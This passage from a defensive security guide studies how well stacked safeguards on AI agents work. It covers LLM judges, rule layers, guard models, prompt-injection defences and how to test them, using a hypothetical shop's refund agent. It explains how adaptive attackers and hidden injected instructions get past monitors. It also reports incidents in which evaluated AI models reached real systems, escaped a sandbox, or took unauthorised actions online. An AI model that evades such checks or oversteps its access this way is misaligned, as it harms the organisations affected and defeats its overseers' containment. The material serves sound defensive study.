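In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) made that count for checks on agents' actions. The study used 1,119 proposed actions, such as commands and pieces of code. According to their labels, a check should block 560, allow 379 and give a warning for 180. Yang counted misses among the 560 dangerous actions.

Yang ran five layers on every action. Four were LLM judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models), and the fifth was a rule layer, in which ordinary software compares the action's text with 174 patterns. The rule layer always gives the same verdict on the same text but, unlike a working refund cap, it can miss a dangerous command written in a form that no pattern describes.

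The table shows two pairs. The last two columns are arithmetic from Yang's counts.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Observed joint miss rate | Correlation | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges (Claude Haiku and Claude Opus) | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| Rule layer and one LLM judge (Claude Opus) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | −0.02 | 2.1 |

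The two judges each have a miss rate of 59/560 = 0.1054. The product of these rates is 0.0111, the observed joint miss rate is 0.0518, and the difference is 0.0407. Because the two rates are equal, the square root in the formula is 0.1054 × 0.8946 = 0.0943. Dividing 0.0407 by 0.0943 gives a correlation of 0.43. The same steps for the rule layer and the judge give a correlation very close to zero.

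*Equivalent layers* is Yang's measure of how many independent layers would have the same joint miss rate as the real stack. Let *g* be the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is √(*p*₁*p*₂), and let *P* be the observed joint miss rate. The measure is the number *n* for which *g*ⁿ = *P*, so *n* = ln *P* / ln *g*. One judge lets through 10.5%, and two independent judges would let through 1.1%. The real pair let through 5.2%, so it is equivalent to ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 = 1.3 independent layers. For the rules and the judge, *g* is 0.119 and *n* is 2.1. Yang's published values are 1.32 and 2.06.

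Claude Opus alone missed 59 dangerous actions. Claude Haiku caught 30 of those, although a judge of the same accuracy whose errors were independent of Opus's would have caught about 53. The rule layer caught 52 of the 59, even though on its own it was less accurate than Haiku.

Other pairs followed the same pattern. When Yang counted only outright blocks as catches, any two judges gave 1.2 to 1.4 equivalent layers, all four together gave about 1.7, and the rules with any one judge gave 1.9 to 2.1. Using a second judge from another company helped little. A DeepSeek model, paired with each of the other judges on two of the three collections of actions, gave 1.3 to 1.4 equivalent layers.

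It is unclear why the judges fail together. Some actions are hard to judge, and Yang estimates that this difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the extra joint misses, depending on the measure. In a test with few cases, Yang also found that disguised commands got past both judges less often than undisguised ones.

The result for the rules is less certain than the table may suggest, because it rests on seven joint misses. Converted back into a miss rate, Yang's 95% interval for that pair runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be well above the 1.4% that multiplication predicts. The results also didn't meet the standard Yang had set in advance for declaring a pair independent. The study found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but it didn't rule one out.

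Yang also wrote the rule layer, and the three collections of actions come from the same project. On a collection from another team, every layer missed most of the dangerous commands. The overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses there was about halfway between the level expected if they failed independently and the maximum their miss rates allowed. It was still smaller than the overlap between pairs of judges.

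No attacker in this study adapted to the gates, so the study's miss rates describe only the actions in its collections. An attacker who learns the 174 patterns can write a command that matches none of them. The rule layer's miss rate for that attacker is close to 100%, so the two layers together miss about as much as the judge alone.

### A better layer can add nothing

Yang's results show that a detector's individual miss rate can be a poor measure of its value in a particular stack, though companies usually compare detectors this way.

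Yang extended the rule layer with a pack of rules for cloud services. The layer's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, again counting only outright blocks as catches. But when Yang added the improved layer to stacks of three judges, it contributed the same extra catches as the old one, because nearly all the actions it newly caught were ones that every judge already caught. A buyer who looked only at the layer's own miss rate would have expected an improvement that the stack did not show. This result comes from a single rule pack, and others may well do better.

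Stacks of three judges missed 19 to 32 of the 560 dangerous actions, depending on which three Yang chose. Adding the rule layer caught 17 to 28 of the missed actions, while adding the remaining judge caught 0 to 13.

How well a set of rules works as a second layer depends on the area where it is used. On the two collections that the project team had used to tune or repair the rules, the rule layer missed about 6% of dangerous actions. On a third collection, about cloud permissions, secrets and infrastructure, it missed 52.9% (46 of 87), because the default rules don't cover that area. The 13.4% in the table is an average over all three, so a different mix of actions would have produced a different figure. A layer that misses half of the dangerous actions lets through about half of whatever the other layer misses, even if their failures are independent.

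The number of equivalent layers can hide this weakness because Yang designed it to measure overlap rather than accuracy. One simple blocklist in the study missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. Pairing it with a judge would give a score above 1.8 even if the blocklist caught nothing that the judge missed. Anyone who quotes this score should also give the joint miss rate.

### How the scoring and the model version change the answer

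A judge in Yang's study could return "review", which passes the action to a human. The table counts a "review" verdict as a catch, which is reasonable if the human makes the right decision, but the study had no human reviewers.

Whether escalations count as catches matters most for GPT-5.5, which escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions by returning "review". It missed 1.4% if these count as catches, making it the most accurate judge, and 9.8% if they count as misses, about the same as the others. Yang lists five conclusions that reversed with this choice, and in every one, counting escalations as catches made the judge that escalated most look better. "Reversed" is a little strong for some of them, since the apparent advantage of mixing judges from different companies, for example, halved but did not change sign. The choice could still affect a purchasing decision considerably, as the number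 of extra catches from adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges fell from 21 to 13.

The shop has the same problem with emails that its software holds back. The classifier has caught the attacks if an employee reads each email and recognises them, but it has caught nothing if the employee releases the whole queue every evening without looking. The shop therefore has to decide what counts as a catch before it calculates anything.

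Yang also discovered that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches, although he had requested Claude Opus 5 for all of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each call. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud collection but only 32% of those in the collection used for tuning. Both pairs in the table include this judge, so its 59 misses come from a mixture of two models. When Yang separated the versions, the rule layer's misses were still almost uncorrelated with those of either one.

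Individual miss rates varied widely between model versions. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. The same recorded version could also behave differently under different test conditions. Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless actions in one run and on 6 in another. Pairs of judges still overlapped much more than rules and judges did. A company could reasonably treat that pattern as a reason to try a different kind of control, but it shouldn't use these miss rates in its own calculation.

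### What changes when someone attacks the layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a chat model and tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests that the model was supposed to refuse. The safeguards were a guard model, two filters for unusual text, two detectors that read the chat model's internal activity, a system prompt that encouraged refusals, and a method that ran several altered copies of each prompt and followed the majority of the responses.

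An attacker can adapt to each safeguard, so researchers who compare safeguards may be measuring quite different things. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities:

| Quantity | What the researchers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Co-vulnerability | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts adapted to it | Whether the same harmful requests can somehow get past each safeguard |
| Co-failure | Give every safeguard the same prompts | Whether the safeguards miss the same inputs, which is what the formula describes |
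| Assembled-stack residual | Attack the complete stack | How often an attacker gets past everything the company has deployed |

Suppose an attacker writes two emails to get the shop's agent to leak an address. One gets past the classifier but not the output filter, and the other would get past the output filter but not the classifier. The co-vulnerability is complete because both layers fail on the same request, yet neither email gets past both. A calculation based on separate attacks on each layer would underestimate their combined protection here. It can also overestimate that protection in other cases, because the layers run in sequence and one may change what the next one receives.

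For co-vulnerability, the correlations between pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared these with repeated runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards. Two such runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.03, a difference too small for the experiment to detect. The correlations therefore aren't enough to show that the safeguards share weaknesses.

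Most of the agreement can be explained without a shared flaw in the safeguards, because the chat model gives harmful answers to some requests much more readily than to others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment couldn't show that any particular two shared a weakness.

To measure co-failure, the researchers gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. Two of the safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Users of either one received the unprotected model's answers, which were harmful 73.5% of the time. Two others blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. Someone who saw only the correlations might look for a flaw that these safeguards share, when the problem is that they blocked almost nothing. Including the unprotected model in the comparison reveals this.

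The guard model was the only safeguard that greatly reduced the attack's success, from 74% to 3%. Under a second automated attack, it let through 19%. The second attack tried only about one thirtieth as many candidate prompts, so greater effort can't explain its higher success rate. A guard model's miss rate depends on the attack, so an analyst can't look up a single number for the formula. If the shop used 3% and faced an attacker using the second method, its estimate of the layer's miss rate would be too low by a factor of six.

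To see how well separate results predict the whole, the researchers also attacked assembled stacks. With the guard model included, so few attacks succeeded that the comparison had little value: 2.3% for the complete stack and 3.0% for the guard model alone. The six other safeguards gave a clearer result:

| Estimate for the six safeguards without the guard model | Share of attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
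| Product of the separate rates (arithmetic) | 14% |
| Requests that got past every safeguard when attacked separately | 47% |
| Attack on the assembled stack | 57% |
| Strongest of the six alone | 65% |

Multiplying the layers' individual miss rates gave a result that was wrong by a factor of four. Counting the requests that got past every layer when each was tested alone was much more accurate, but still too optimistic. The six layers together improved on the strongest single layer by about seven percentage points before rounding. Four pairs that the researchers tested were no better than the stronger layer in each pair.

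These tests used the chat models Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B, small models from 2023 that are far behind current ones. The attacks were single requests for harmful answers, without tools or planted instructions, so the percentages don't apply to a modern support agent. The direction of the error may carry over better, because it appeared on both models. Llama 2 resisted the attacks much more strongly, but the six safeguards still let through 6.3%, compared with the 1.3% predicted from their separate results.

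### Defences that catch different attacks

Stacking looks more worthwhile in an experiment with human attackers than in these results. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) used an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. The researchers work for Lakera, a security company with an interest in the subject, but their dataset is unusually large, with about 280,000 prompts collected from more than 15,000 players in October and November 2024.

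Three levels of the game each added one defence to a basic instruction not to reveal the password. One used a simple check for particular words, another used an LLM judge that read both the prompt and the reply, and the third used a long, detailed system prompt. The last prompts from players' sessions were then resubmitted to all three defences. All three blocked the same attack in only 14.5% of cases, and each defence caught some attacks that the other two missed.

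The 14.5% counts attacks that all three defences caught. The other attacks may have got past one defence, two or all three, so the figure does not give a joint miss rate. It does show that the three defences were far from interchangeable.

The game's final level combined all three defences and blocked a reply if any of them was triggered. Everyone who reached it had already beaten each defence separately, so co-vulnerability, in Alotaibi and Ahmed's terms, was complete. Yet only 2.9% to 6.4% of those who played the level, depending on the task given to the chatbot, found a single prompt that beat all three. Some players may have lost interest rather than run out of ideas, so the figures partly reflect patience, and an attacker with money at stake would probably try harder.

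What the layers did helps explain the difference from the seven safeguards. Four of the seven blocked almost none of the attacks they faced, so there was little to combine. In the game, each defence stopped some attacks, and the defences used different information. The word check compared text, the judge read the finished reply, and the system prompt influenced the model as it wrote. Yang's rules and judges also examined actions in different ways and overlapped little. This evidence doesn't show that different methods always fail differently, and the game used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. But it is a good reason to try a different kind of control before adding a second one of the same kind.

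The researchers also simulated a rule that ends a session after the combined defence has flagged three prompts. It stopped 75% of the attacks that none of the three defences had detected individually, because many of those attackers had already triggered an alarm with earlier prompts. The shop could use a similar rule for a customer whose emails the classifier keeps flagging. A calculation based on single emails would not include the benefit of such a rule.

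### The cost in false refusals

Each added detector can also block harmless messages. If the shop holds back an email or reply whenever either detector objects, the share of harmless messages affected is

*F* = *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *b*

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the detectors' separate rates of false refusals and *b* is the share of harmless messages that both would block. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 3% of customers' messages and the output filter wrongly blocks 4%. If these errors are independent, *b* is 0.12% and the pair blocks 6.9%. If the filter blocks every message that the classifier blocks, the total is only 4%. Overlap makes a stack worse at stopping attacks but reduces its cost to ordinary customers. A detector that works differently from the others may catch new attacks and also annoy new customers.

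Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals on 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. The unprotected chat model refused 8% of them, and the safeguards refused between 8% and 39% when tested individually. In those individual tests, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. The full stack would have refused 60% too if the safeguards also acted separately within it, but it refused 83%.

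The difference came from 23 harmless prompts that were refused only when the safeguards were combined, because some safeguards change how the model generates its answer. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the complete stack refused 398. These prompt sets are harder than normal customer emails, and the chat model is old, so a shop should not expect refusals on that scale. But few companies would keep a support agent that refused to help even a tenth of its customers.

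The guard model alone let through 3.0% of attacks in the main test and refused 26% of the 100 harmless prompts. Adding the six other safeguards reduced the share of attacks that got through to 2.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, and raised false refusals to 83%.

Counting only refused or blocked messages can also miss some of a defense's side effects on ordinary use. Pfister and colleagues found that the detailed system prompt made the chatbot's replies to ordinary questions noticeably shorter and changed their content, even when the chatbot refused nothing.

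A company can block only when two detectors both raise a flag, instead of when either does. This prevents many false refusals but lets through any attack that either detector misses. With the shop's invented miss rates of 10% and 20%, and independent failures, blocking on either flag misses 2% of attacks, while requiring both misses 28%. Pfister and colleagues compared every possible way of combining their three defences. The best choice depended on how much weight they gave to security and to usability, and for some weights it lay between blocking on any one flag and requiring all three.

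### What the shop can work out from its parts

Separate tests still cap the joint miss rate, because on a fixed set of attacks, two detectors that don't affect each other can't both miss more than the better one misses alone. For the message that sends data to an outside address, the invented miss rates of 10% and 20% therefore put the joint rate between 0% and 10%. The shop should plan for 10% until it runs both detectors on the same messages. If it multiplies the two rates and enters 2% in the matrix, it assumes without evidence that the detectors' misses are independent.

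That ceiling doesn't hold for an attacker who adapts. The better detector may have missed only 10% of last year's attacks but still miss most attacks written to evade it. The ceiling can also fail if one safeguard changes the input to another. On Llama 2, the six safeguards together let through 6.3% of attacks, slightly more than the 5.3% the strongest let through alone.

Separate tests can also identify a detector that blocks nothing, so the shop can repair or remove it before testing combinations. The results can suggest which pairs are worth trying. For example, two LLM judges that read the same email are a less promising pair than a judge and a rule that checks whether every recipient belongs to the customer's account.

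The shop can't get the joint miss rate from its normal logs. When the software holds back an email, the agent never writes a reply, so nobody learns whether the output filter would have caught the leak. When both detectors miss an attack, there may be no record of it. To measure the joint rate, the shop has to send the same known attacks through both layers, keep the second layer running even when the first flags one, and save each layer's verdict on each case along with the model version that produced it. It also has to send attacks and ordinary emails through the complete agent with every control switched on, because only that test includes how the layers affect one another.

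For refunds above $100, the formula gives a joint miss rate of zero if the cap works, even if the system prompt and the classifier fail every time. But if the cap was entered in the wrong currency or applied to only one of two payment routes, it can fail for every request that takes the faulty route. The shop would therefore learn more by trying to obtain a $101 refund through each route than by estimating how often the classifier and the prompt fail together.

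## Testing whether the recorded controls work

The shop's matrix lists the refund cap as "enforcement, documented" because a programmer saw the $100 limit in the payment service's settings. The shop can rely on the cap only if the check exists in the running system, its configuration matches the description, it covers every path a refund can take, and it holds when somebody tries to get around it.

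A control can pass some of these steps and fail the next. A spending cap set in the wrong currency passes only the first step, and a cap that covers one of two payment routes passes only the first two.

### Examine, interview and test

SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022), the companion volume to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, contains procedures for assessing the controls in that catalogue. To gather evidence, assessors *examine* documents, settings and code, *interview* the people involved, and *test* a control by operating it under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

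Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, adapt these procedures for companies that hold sensitive government information. They break each requirement into statements that an assessor can check separately. For a rule about administrator accounts, the assessor determines whether the organisation has defined who may have one, whether only those people have one, and whether they use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. The shop can treat its cap in the same way:

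| Step | What the shop needs to know about the cap | Method that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | The running payment service contains a check on the amount | Examine the code or settings |
| Its configuration matches the description | The limit is $100, in the right currency, and active | Examine the live settings, then test with one request |
| It lies on the path | Every refund the agent can request goes through the check | Examine the map of the system, then test each route |
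| It works under attack | Nobody can get the agent to pay out more than $100 at once | Test, with someone trying to defeat it |

An interview can't establish any of these steps for a piece of software, because a manager who says the cap works is only reporting a belief. Interviews are more useful for learning what the documents omit, such as a second payment route or the names of everyone who can change the limit. They also suit controls that people carry out. The written procedure for the weekly log review shows what the employee should do, and an interview may show that they skip it in busy weeks. To find out whether they would notice a bad refund, the shop has to test them with one.

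Assessors also choose how deeply to look and how much to cover. Reading the cap's code goes deeper than reading its settings page, and trying all the payment routes covers more than trying one.

Ross and Pillitteri allow two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". An assessor uses the second when a control may have a problem or when there is too little information to decide. "Other than satisfied" is a sensible default for the shop's many "assumed" cells, which shouldn't count as protection until someone has checked them. But the shop should note which reason applies, so that it knows whether to repair a filter or test it.

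### A test plan for large refunds

The row for refunds above $100 is a good place to start because it has four controls and the shop thinks it is well protected. The developers' dozen test emails did not test the payment service's cap. The agent followed its prompt and refused every one, so the service never received a request above $100.

In this hypothetical plan, a tester works on a copy of the agent that has the same model version, prompt and classifier settings as the live system, but uses made-up customers and no real money. The tester writes 200 emails that try in different ways to get more than $100, and collects a few hundred ordinary emails to measure false refusals.

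The tester begins with each control alone:

- **Refund cap.** A programmer sends requests straight to the payment service. It should accept $100 and reject $100.01 and $400, on every route and in every currency the shop uses.
- **Email classifier.** The tester runs all the emails through it and counts the attacks it misses and the ordinary emails it flags.
- **System prompt.** With the classifier and the cap off, the tester sends each attack email several times and counts how often the model requests too much. The tester then repeats this without the sentence about refunds. The model may refuse some large refunds anyway, and the sentence deserves credit only for the difference.
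- **Log review.** A manager adds a completed $400 refund to a copy of the log and waits to see whether the employee reports it. The procedure tells the employee to look for rejected refunds, so they may well miss it.

Next, the tester sends the 200 attack emails through the complete agent, because layers can affect one another. Finally, the tester repeats that run with one control switched off at a time. The results might look like this (all figures are invented):

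| Setup | Emails that lead the model to request more than $100 | Emails that lead to a payment above $100 |
|---|---|---|
| All controls on | 3 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Refund sentence removed from the prompt | 19 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Classifier off | 24 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Cap off | 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 |

The requests show that the sentence and the classifier both greatly reduce how often the agent depends on the cap, which would matter if an employee later entered the wrong limit. The payments alone don't show this effect. The four payments made with the cap off show that the cap stops attacks that get past everything else. The difference between three and four requests is probably due to chance, since the model can respond differently to the same email.

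If the model had requested nothing above $100 in the full run, the absence of payments above that amount would have been no evidence that the cap worked. The programmer's direct requests test the cap regardless of what the model requests.

A fair comparison of defences needs the same attacks in every setup. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) describes paired runs of this kind for OpenClaw, a system in which several agents can run commands on a computer. The runs keep the attacks, settings and random seeds the same and change only the defence, so any difference in results comes from the defence. But the paper reports results only for a combination of defences, so finding out which ones are worth installing would require repeating the runs with the defences separated.

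They also propose scoring how well two controls complement each other by taking the reduction in risk from both together and subtracting the sum of the reductions from each alone. They interpret a negative score as overlap, which can mislead when two controls act on the same attack. If 40% of attacks succeed without controls and each control independently stops half of them, each alone lowers the rate by 20 percentage points and both together lower it by 30. The score is −10 points, although neither control's misses depend on the other's. The shop would do better to compare the joint miss rate directly.

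### Keeping the tests contained

When a tester switches controls off, the remaining ones matter more. An uncapped copy of the shop's agent could pay out real money if somebody left it connected to the live payment service. Recent incidents at AI companies show how easily people can be wrong about such a connection.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The models still had their safety training, but Anthropic had deliberately left out the classifiers and monitoring it uses in its released products. It relied on the test environment to keep the models off the internet. The models' instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access (Tarre, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, 2026), but the models could reach the internet because of what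 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes as a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment.

An engineer could have checked this before the first run. They would try to contact their own outside server from inside the environment, using exactly the settings of the real evaluation. The attempt should fail, and the server should record nothing.

Reading transcripts is a much less efficient way to find such a fault. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them, according to a passage quoted in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Willison, 2026). A reviewer who read 300 of those runs at random would have had about a 1% chance of seeing any of the six. The earliest incident took place in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day.

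In July, a model that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of its sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says it had disabled internet access for some tasks but gave models access to Artifactory, a third-party product, so they could install software packages. An entry reading "no internet access" would therefore have been incomplete, because containment also depended on Artifactory's security. To find such dependencies, an assessor would list every connection the sandbox allows, then examine and test the system at the other end of each one as if it were part of the sandbox.

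Either check could miss a flaw in a correctly configured barrier. The sandbox that OpenAI's long-running model escaped blocked outside access at first, so it would have passed a test that made a single connection attempt. Only a sustained attempt to break out could have revealed the weakness.

In another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August, the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. Anthropic recounts that the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet. A connection attempt would have succeeded as intended, so for a test like that, the assessor has to check whether anything outside the model limits which systems it can act on.

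Before switching anything off, the shop's tester confirms that the copy can't reach the live payment service and that an email it sends to an outside account never arrives.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Every test in the plan needs a way to tell success from failure. For a refund test, as in the log review, the payment service's record is better evidence than the agent's replies. A script that searches the replies for a phrase such as "your refund is on its way" can give the wrong result, because the model can write that phrase after the payment service has rejected the request, and an attacker can ask it to.

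*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) studies what happens when a test tool ignores this difference. The tool looks for security holes in web services. When one of its fixed rules detects a hole, it reports the finding as "confirmed by observation", but it treats an LLM judge's verdict as an opinion. The attacker controls the text that a web service returns and wants the tool to confirm a hole that isn't there. Such false findings could push real ones down the queue.

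One rule looked for exposed sensitive data by searching the response for certain words. Adding the sentence "no password is returned to the client" made two versions of the rule report a vulnerability in 88% of cases, though a human reader would have taken it as a sign that the service was safe.

The fixed rules were easier to fool than the LLM judges. An attacker could fool the main rule by controlling 2% of the response, but needed to control a median of 50% to fool the judges. This complicates the usual preference for ordinary software over models. The main rule always gave the same verdict on the same text, but that didn't protect it from an attacker who could write part of the text.

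Fujiyama and Shamim found that they could predict whether an attacker could fool a check from where its deciding information came from. They fooled nine of the tool's 15 checks. All nine relied on something the attacker could write and knew how to imitate. The other six relied on information outside the attacker's control, such as a random value the tester had generated for that run or a change the tester could read back from the server. They then made predictions for 16 more checks before attacking them. All 16 predictions were correct, but only 13 were correct under the original assumptions about the attacker's powers, which they had widened after one wrong prediction.

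Rewriting the rule for exposed data didn't solve the problem. Of six versions, the two that resisted misleading sentences raised false alarms on 66% and 79% of unmodified responses. Adding a panel of LLM judges didn't help either, because the combination confirmed a hole if either the rule or the panel did. Attacks succeeded against the combination 99% of the time, compared with 97% for the rule alone and 6% for the panel alone.

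The researchers then hardened the tool. The new version confirmed a hole only if it had evidence that could not have been written by the attacker, or if at least two of the weaker checks agreed. In 1,932 attacked cases, the attacks' success rate fell from 97% to zero. The tool's sensitivity, the share of real holes that it confirms, also fell, from 100% to 18%. Most of the 39 real findings had triggered only one weaker check, so it no longer confirmed them.

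Adding a third verdict, "escalate", recovered all the lost findings by passing every undecided case to a human, and no attack produced a false confirmation. But a human would have to examine about 32 of the 39 real findings by Fujiyama and Shamim's own figures, although they describe the extra work as arising only during an attack. The tool also escalated 97% of the attacked cases, so an attacker could still overload the staff.

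The result of zero should be read with some caution. The attacks came from a fixed list, and two weaker checks that agree still depend on text the attacker wrote. In a separate test, the researchers triggered a three-condition rule in every case by writing all three fields themselves. They also assume that the attacker is a third party. A hostile service under test would receive the tester's secret values and could imitate the stronger evidence as well. Most of the cases came from one application, findings counted as real based on the tool's own classification, and both researchers have ties to the company that makes the tool. The finding that checks depend on attacker-written data is better supported, because it also held for almost all of the 10,925 public scanner checks the researchers scored, though they worked from the checks' specifications and did not attack live systems.

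### Enforcement that trusts the attacker's data

The same weakness can affect a control that blocks actions. A fixed rule works regardless of the model's output only if an attacker can't influence the information the rule uses.

The shop's cap reads the amount from the model's request, which a misleading email can influence. The cap still works because the payment service pays the same amount that it checks, so an attacker who gets the model to enter $90 receives $90. Suppose the shop added a rule that no refund may exceed the price of the item, and let the model supply the price. A customer could then claim that a $20 lamp had cost $95, and the software would check an inflated refund against an inflated price and approve it. The payment service should look up the price in the order database instead.

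The restriction on order records should be tested further for the same reason. The programmer's test did not cover an attacker who poses as another customer. If the surrounding software identifies customers by the sender's email address, and nothing verifies that address, an attacker can forge the identity that the restriction relies on. The tester can check this by sending a message with a test customer's address forged as the sender. Until then, the "tested" mark covers only the database's rule, not the identity passed to it.

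The analyst should record which values each enforcement cell's rule reads and who can write them. A programmer can usually find this in the code before anyone runs an attack.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the tester sends 300 attack emails and none succeeds. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each email independently has a probability *p* of success, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

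(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. A higher rate is possible, but it would produce 300 clean trials in a row less than one time in twenty.

The developers' dozen emails were far weaker evidence. The approximation is rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate, so the prompt could fail on one such email in five and still pass that test. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

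The bound depends on the trials being independent. If the 300 emails are ten ideas with thirty rewordings each, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, for which the bound is 26%. Developers can also weaken the evidence by repairing the system after a failure and rerunning the same emails. A clean second run shows that the system now handles those emails, but the tester needs new ones to learn how it handles other emails.

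The formula assumes that real attacks come from the same collection as the tester's, and an adaptive attacker violates that assumption. The attacker sees which emails fail, changes them and keeps the one that works, so the success rate can go from near zero to near 100% in an afternoon. Testing with fixed emails can't put an upper limit on that rate, however many trials are clean. Even the two automated attacks in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study got past the same guard model at very different rates.

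The shop therefore needs a second kind of test, in which a skilled tester is given the prompt and the classifier's verdicts and has two days to try to get a large refund. NIST's catalogue, as Open Security Architecture reproduces it, describes penetration testing as a measure of resistance within limits such as time, resources and skills. If the tester fails, the shop should record those limits next to the result. "No success in two days by one tester who knew the prompt" is more informative than a percentage, and it shows that a more patient attacker might do better.

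Repeating the same request adds almost no evidence about whether the refund cap works, so the tester should try different routes, currencies and kinds of refund instead.

### Average and worst-case risk

A single average over all the attack emails can hide the most important result. Jamshidi and colleagues gave OpenClaw an average and a worst-case risk score for each run. The average score was 0.082 and never rose above 0.116. The worst-case score averaged 0.173, about twice as high, and reached 0.330.

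The average effect of their defences concealed a similar spread. Overall, the defences lowered the attack success rate by ten percentage points. The change in the risk score depended heavily on the type of attack:

| Type of injected instruction | Change in risk score with the defences on |
|---|---|
| Gives the model a false role | −0.15 |
| Pushes the model to use a tool | −0.06 |
| Imitates a policy to override the rules | −0.03 |
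| Hides in other text | +0.01 |

The defences worked best against the more obvious attacks and did nothing useful against hidden instructions. An attacker who learned this would use hidden instructions every time, so the average result across attack types would no longer reflect how well the defences protect the system.

The weakest component can also matter more than the average one. When OpenClaw carried out any action that at least one of its agents proposed, attacks succeeded in 24% of trials with one agent and 86% with seven. Requiring at least half of the seven agents to agree lowered the rate to 48%, still twice the rate for a single agent.

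The exact figures deserve little weight. In another part of the study, each of the three models followed injected instructions in 31% to 37% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with 24% for a single agent. Jamshidi and colleagues also fixed their attacks in advance and acknowledge that they may have missed what an adaptive attacker could do, so real attacks could succeed more often than in their worst case.

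The shop can avoid the problem by reporting results separately for each kind of attack. If 150 of its 200 emails are blunt demands that all fail, and 50 are plausible stories, five of which succeed, the overall success rate is 2.5%, but the rate for plausible stories is 10%. The shop should enter the 10% in its matrix, along with the number of emails it is based on.

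## Deciding what to do about each gap

An organization can't close every gap at once, and some may not be worth closing. It needs to decide which to deal with first, and how.

### Ranking the gaps

The analyst ranks each gap by how bad the consequence could be, who can trigger the event, and whether any enforcement outside the model would limit the harm if the model did exactly what an attacker wanted. Harm that the shop can't undo, such as emailing a customer's address to a stranger, should rank above harm that only costs money, such as a false refund that the shop can write off.

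| Risk | Harm | Who or what can cause it | Enforcement that limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poisoned article sends customers to a fake refund page | Theft of card details | Anyone who can change an imported product page | None |
| A customer's data goes to an outside address | Permanent loss of privacy | Anyone who gets a customer to forward a message, or the model by mistake | None |
| A thief uses the agent's credential | Any number of refunds | Anyone who obtains the credential | None on the total |
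| Customers collect many small refunds with false claims | Any number of refunds | Any customer | None on the total |
| The model invents returns terms | Broken promises, perhaps compensation | The model, without an attacker | None |
| The agent reveals its system prompt | Very little | Any customer | None |
| An email obtains a refund above $100 | A large payment | Any customer | Refund cap |
| An email obtains another customer's order | Permanent loss of privacy | Any customer | Order database |

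The system prompt has no enforcement, but it ranks low because it contains no credentials. For the last two rows, the $101 refund test and the forged-sender test matter more than new controls. The two tests take perhaps an hour, so the shop should do both before the larger repairs.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a quick way to judge exposure to prompt injection. It advises that an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with outsiders. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval. The shop's agent has all three. The shop can't stop reading strangers' emails, and the agent would be nearly useless without access to orders, so the shop has to restrict what the agent can do and whom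 it can write to.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes or "lower consequence outcomes" of injection, such as misinformation in a reply. The second limitation matters to the shop because an agent doesn't need private data to send a customer to a fake refund page. It could satisfy the rule and still cause the harm at the top of the table.

### Why likelihood scores can mislead

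Many organisations score each risk's likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Terrorism analysts have used a similar formula, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations among its factors and can't show how best to divide a budget for defence.

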